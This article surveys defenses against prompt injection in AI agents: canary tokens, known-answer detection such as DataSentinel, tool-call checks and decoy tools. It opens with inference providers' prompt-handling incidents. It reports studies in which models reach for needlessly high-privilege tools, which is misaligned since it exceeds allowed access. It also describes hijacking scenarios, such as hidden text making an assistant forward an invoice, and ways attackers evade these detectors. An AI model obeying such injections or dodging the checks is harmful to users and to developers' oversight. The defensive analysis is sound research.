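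Scanning the model's output could not have revealed these thefts, because the attackers copied prompts inside the provider's systems and the replies could look normal. The study doesn't give a detection rate because a thief who copied prompts without using a link or key would have gone unnoticed.

On 22 November, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many model providers, announced its response in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers and withdrew "zero data retention" status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. An endpoint is a provider's access point for a particular model, and the status means the provider doesn't routinely store prompts or replies after processing them. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

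A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence of theft than a login with a planted key. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, reports the AI company MiniMax's explanation that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and automatically opened some of them, including links in requests marked for zero data retention. MiniMax said it had found no sign, apart from those visits, that prompts or replies had reached third parties. The visits did show that its systems were processing customers' prompts in a way the privacy setting had not prevented.

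## Can a canary token reveal a hijacking that leaks nothing?

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize a web page, and hidden text on the page makes the assistant use its email tool to forward an invoice to a stranger before it writes a normal summary. Neither the email nor the summary contains any of the system prompt, so a check like Rebuff's doesn't detect the hijacking.

A planted string can reveal some hijackings that leak nothing if the developer reverses the test. The developer instructs a model to print a secret string and raises an alarm if the string is missing. The developer can also catch some of these attacks by planting a fake tool and raising an alarm if the model calls it. An attacker can get past either check.

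### Telling the model to print the token

In its hijacking mode, Vigil adds a prefix to the prompt that tells the model to include the token in every reply. Vigil then searches the reply for the token, as it does in leakage mode, but here a missing token suggests a hijacking. An injection that replaces the model's task may also displace the instruction to print the token. If a customer persuades the shop's chatbot to drop its instructions and write a poem, the poem may well arrive without the token. The application should remove the token from normal replies before customers see them, since a customer who sees the token could ask for a poem that includes it.

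The meaning of a match therefore depends on what the model was supposed to do.

| | Token in the reply | No token in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Model told to print it** | The model followed this instruction. It may have followed an attacker's too. | An injection may have displaced the instruction, or the token may be missing for a harmless reason. |
| **Model not told to print it** | Text from the system prompt has probably leaked. | The token didn't leak. The prompt may have leaked in another form, and the model may still be hijacked. |

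A developer who wants to detect both leaks and hijackings needs two tokens, because a string that belongs in every reply can't signal a leak.

An expected token can go missing without an attack. The model may refuse a request without including the token, or reach its length limit before printing it. A strict output format, such as a single number or a database query, may leave no room for it. The *canary token user guide*, which documents another tool, lists truncated replies, safety filters and changes by the model's provider as possible causes.

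Like a leakage check, this test may run only after the model has acted. It might also miss the hijacking in the opening example, where the summary could still contain the token because the assistant did its normal job as well as the attacker's.

### Checking the text before the main model reads it

Known-answer detection can also run as a separate step, before untrusted text reaches the main model. Yohei Nakajima described the idea on Twitter in 2022. A detection model receives the untrusted text after an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the output lacks the key, the detection model has probably followed an instruction in the text. The main model's refusals, length limits and output formats don't affect this test.

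Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, trained a model specifically for this job. Their detection rule is

flag x if k ∉ g(s ‖ x),

where x is the untrusted text, k the key, s the instruction to repeat it, g the detection model, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The key in their experiments was a random string of seven letters.

An ordinary model makes a mediocre detector because it sometimes resists the injection and prints the key. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the detection model to be more vulnerable to injection. They framed the training as a game between an attacker and the detector. The attacker looks for a contaminated text x′ that maximizes

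−ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x′)) − α ℓ(y, f(t ‖ x′)).

Here f is the main model, t its normal instruction and y the output the attacker wants. The loss ℓ is small when a model's output is close to the desired one, so the attacker wants the detection model to print the key and the main model to obey the injection. The detector's training then minimizes

−ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x′)) + β ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x)),

which makes the key less likely after contaminated text and more likely after clean text. The weights α and β, both 1 in the main experiments, balance the terms. Liu and colleagues alternated between the two sides for three rounds, using 500 examples from a summarization dataset. Training took about three hours on one graphics card.

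The main test used seven language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarization. Each task served both as the application's real job and as the attacker's intended job, which gave 49 combinations. Nine existing attacks produced 35,700 contaminated texts. The detection model was a version of Mistral-7B, and the main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew everything about the detector except the key. The table compares DataSentinel with known-answer detection on an untrained Mistral-7B. The table's adaptive rows cover the strongest of these attacks, which used an optimization algorithm to write the contaminated text.

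| Test | Untrained model | DataSentinel |
|---|---:|---:|
| False alarms, by task | 1–10% | 0–1% |
| Missed attacks, strongest existing method | 0–21% | 0–1% |
| Missed adaptive attacks, attacker's task differs from the real one | 18–53% | 0–6% |
| Missed adaptive attacks, both tasks the same | 93% | 87% |

The last row is from an application that judged whether a text was positive or negative, where the attacker wanted a particular verdict. The attacker can get it with wording that misleads the model about the sentiment, without adding a new instruction. Known-answer detection looks for a competing instruction, which such a text may not contain.

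DataSentinel flagged one of 700 clean texts, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.7 percent. The rate may be higher on real documents. Liu and colleagues warn that the detector may flag harmless instructions, which are common in ordinary email (for example, "please confirm by Friday").

Asking a model directly whether a text is malicious used to work much worse. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Mistral-7B wrongly flagged 89 to 100 percent of clean texts, depending on the task. Newer models are far better. GitHub Next's *Canary*, which shares the name but uses no planted string, has models classify untrusted input as harmful or harmless before an agent reads it. In a June 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.8 missed 3 of 295 harmful inputs and flagged none of 295 harmless ones. Only 95 of the harmful inputs were prompt injections, and the rest were malicious software packages,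 so the results aren't directly comparable with DataSentinel's. They do suggest that a secret key may now have less of an advantage over a direct question.

### What a printed key proves

Adaptive attacks later bypassed this kind of defense. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) recounts that in October 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported attack success rates above 90 percent against twelve published defenses.

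The underlying weakness is that a detection model that prints the key may also have followed other instructions. The printed key is even weaker evidence about the main model, which reads the same text after a different instruction and may react differently. Keeping the key secret doesn't solve this, because the detection model can copy the key from its own instruction without the attacker supplying it. CanaryRAG's second run has the same weakness.

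Liu and colleagues showed the gap between the two contexts with StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train models to resist injected instructions. They used each resistant model as both detector and main model, without DataSentinel's training. Under an adaptive attack, the StruQ model missed 99 percent of the contaminated texts and the SecAlign model missed 95 percent. Most of the missed texts failed to achieve the attacker's goal, but 5 percent with StruQ and 4 percent with SecAlign made the same model carry out the injected task. A model that resists injection well can therefore be a poor detector and still carry out some injected tasks. This is a particular problem for Vigil's hijacking mode, which relies on the main model to print the token.

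A defense can also monitor what the model does instead of looking for a string. CheckTool, a module in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), first shows the model a tool's output, such as the text of an email, and checks whether the model tries to call another tool. If it does, CheckTool treats the text as potentially malicious and either rejects it or has a model remove the part that triggered the call. This could catch the web page in the opening example, but it would miss hidden text that only falsifies the summary. It might also flag a colleague's email asking for a meeting if the model responded by opening the calendar.

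### Decoy tools

A decoy tool applies the honeytoken idea to an agent's actions. The developer adds a tool with no legitimate use to the agent's tool list, and any call to it raises an alarm, even if the system prompt doesn't leak and the model prints nothing.

Munirathinam proposed such a detector for prompt-shield, an open-source library, in April 2026 and had implemented it by July. The detector's five default decoys have names such as `admin_shell` and `system_key_dump`. Beelzebub's *Securing AI Agents with Honeypots* had already described the same approach. *HoneyMCP* adds decoys to servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

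Munirathinam claims "one hundred percent precision" for calls to a decoy tool, meaning that every such alarm is a real attack, because no harmless request leads to such a call. The evidence is twenty unit tests, which check that the software recognizes a decoy's name in the formats that different agent frameworks use. They don't measure how often a model calls a decoy by mistake, and Munirathinam has not yet included the detector in the paper's benchmark.

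Models sometimes choose unsuitable tools even when nobody is attacking them. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions for which every available tool was irrelevant. Leading models called a tool 19.8 percent of the time on average, and open-source models did so 37.5 percent of the time.

Models can also choose tools that seem to offer special powers, especially after an ordinary tool fails. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with six tools. Three were ordinary and three had needlessly broad powers, such as writing directly to a database. Any of the six could do the job, but the ordinary tools returned temporary errors at first. Six of the models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30 percent of the tasks before they had tried all the ordinary ones. GPT-5.2 did so in about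 10 percent. It chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5 tasks, but turned to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

These rates probably overstate the risk for decoys, because every tool in the test was useful. Few ordinary tasks need a tool named `system_key_dump`, but an agent whose normal command has just failed might well try `admin_shell`. Beelzebub's sample decoys look even more useful. One is presented as a tool for looking up accounts and resetting passwords, so a support agent could reasonably choose it to help a customer who has forgotten a password.

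Even rare accidental decoy calls would undermine the claim of perfect precision. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 sessions, attackers hijack 10 of them, and the agent calls a decoy in 5 of those. If it also calls one by mistake in 1 of every 10,000 harmless sessions, the developer gets 5 real alarms and 10 false ones, which is a precision of 33 percent.

Clearer descriptions might reduce the mistakes. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the 544 tasks on eight models and added a note on each tool's level of privilege. The notes cut premature use of high-privilege tools by up to 19 percentage points, but on most models they mainly delayed the use of those tools. Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool helped more. On the model that improved most, the share of tasks completed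 without a high-privilege tool rose from 19 to 51 percent. A developer could add similar labels to decoys, though they might deter hijacked agents as well as confused ones.

A user can also set off the alarm. In *HoneyMCP*'s demonstration, the user asks which tools are available, and the expected answer includes the decoys. The user then asks for a decoy by name, and the software records an attack. It would record the same attack if the user were only curious. By default, HoneyMCP then blocks every further tool call in the session. In another mode, the real tools start returning fake data, so after a false alarm an honest user could receive invented results without knowing it.

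The alarm also depends on the attacker wanting something a decoy appears to offer. An injection that sends the agent looking for passwords may lead it to a decoy. An attacker who has read prompt-shield's code can avoid the default decoy names, although developers can change them. In the opening example, the attacker needs only the assistant's real email tool, so the assistant has no reason to touch a decoy and the invoice goes out without an alarm.
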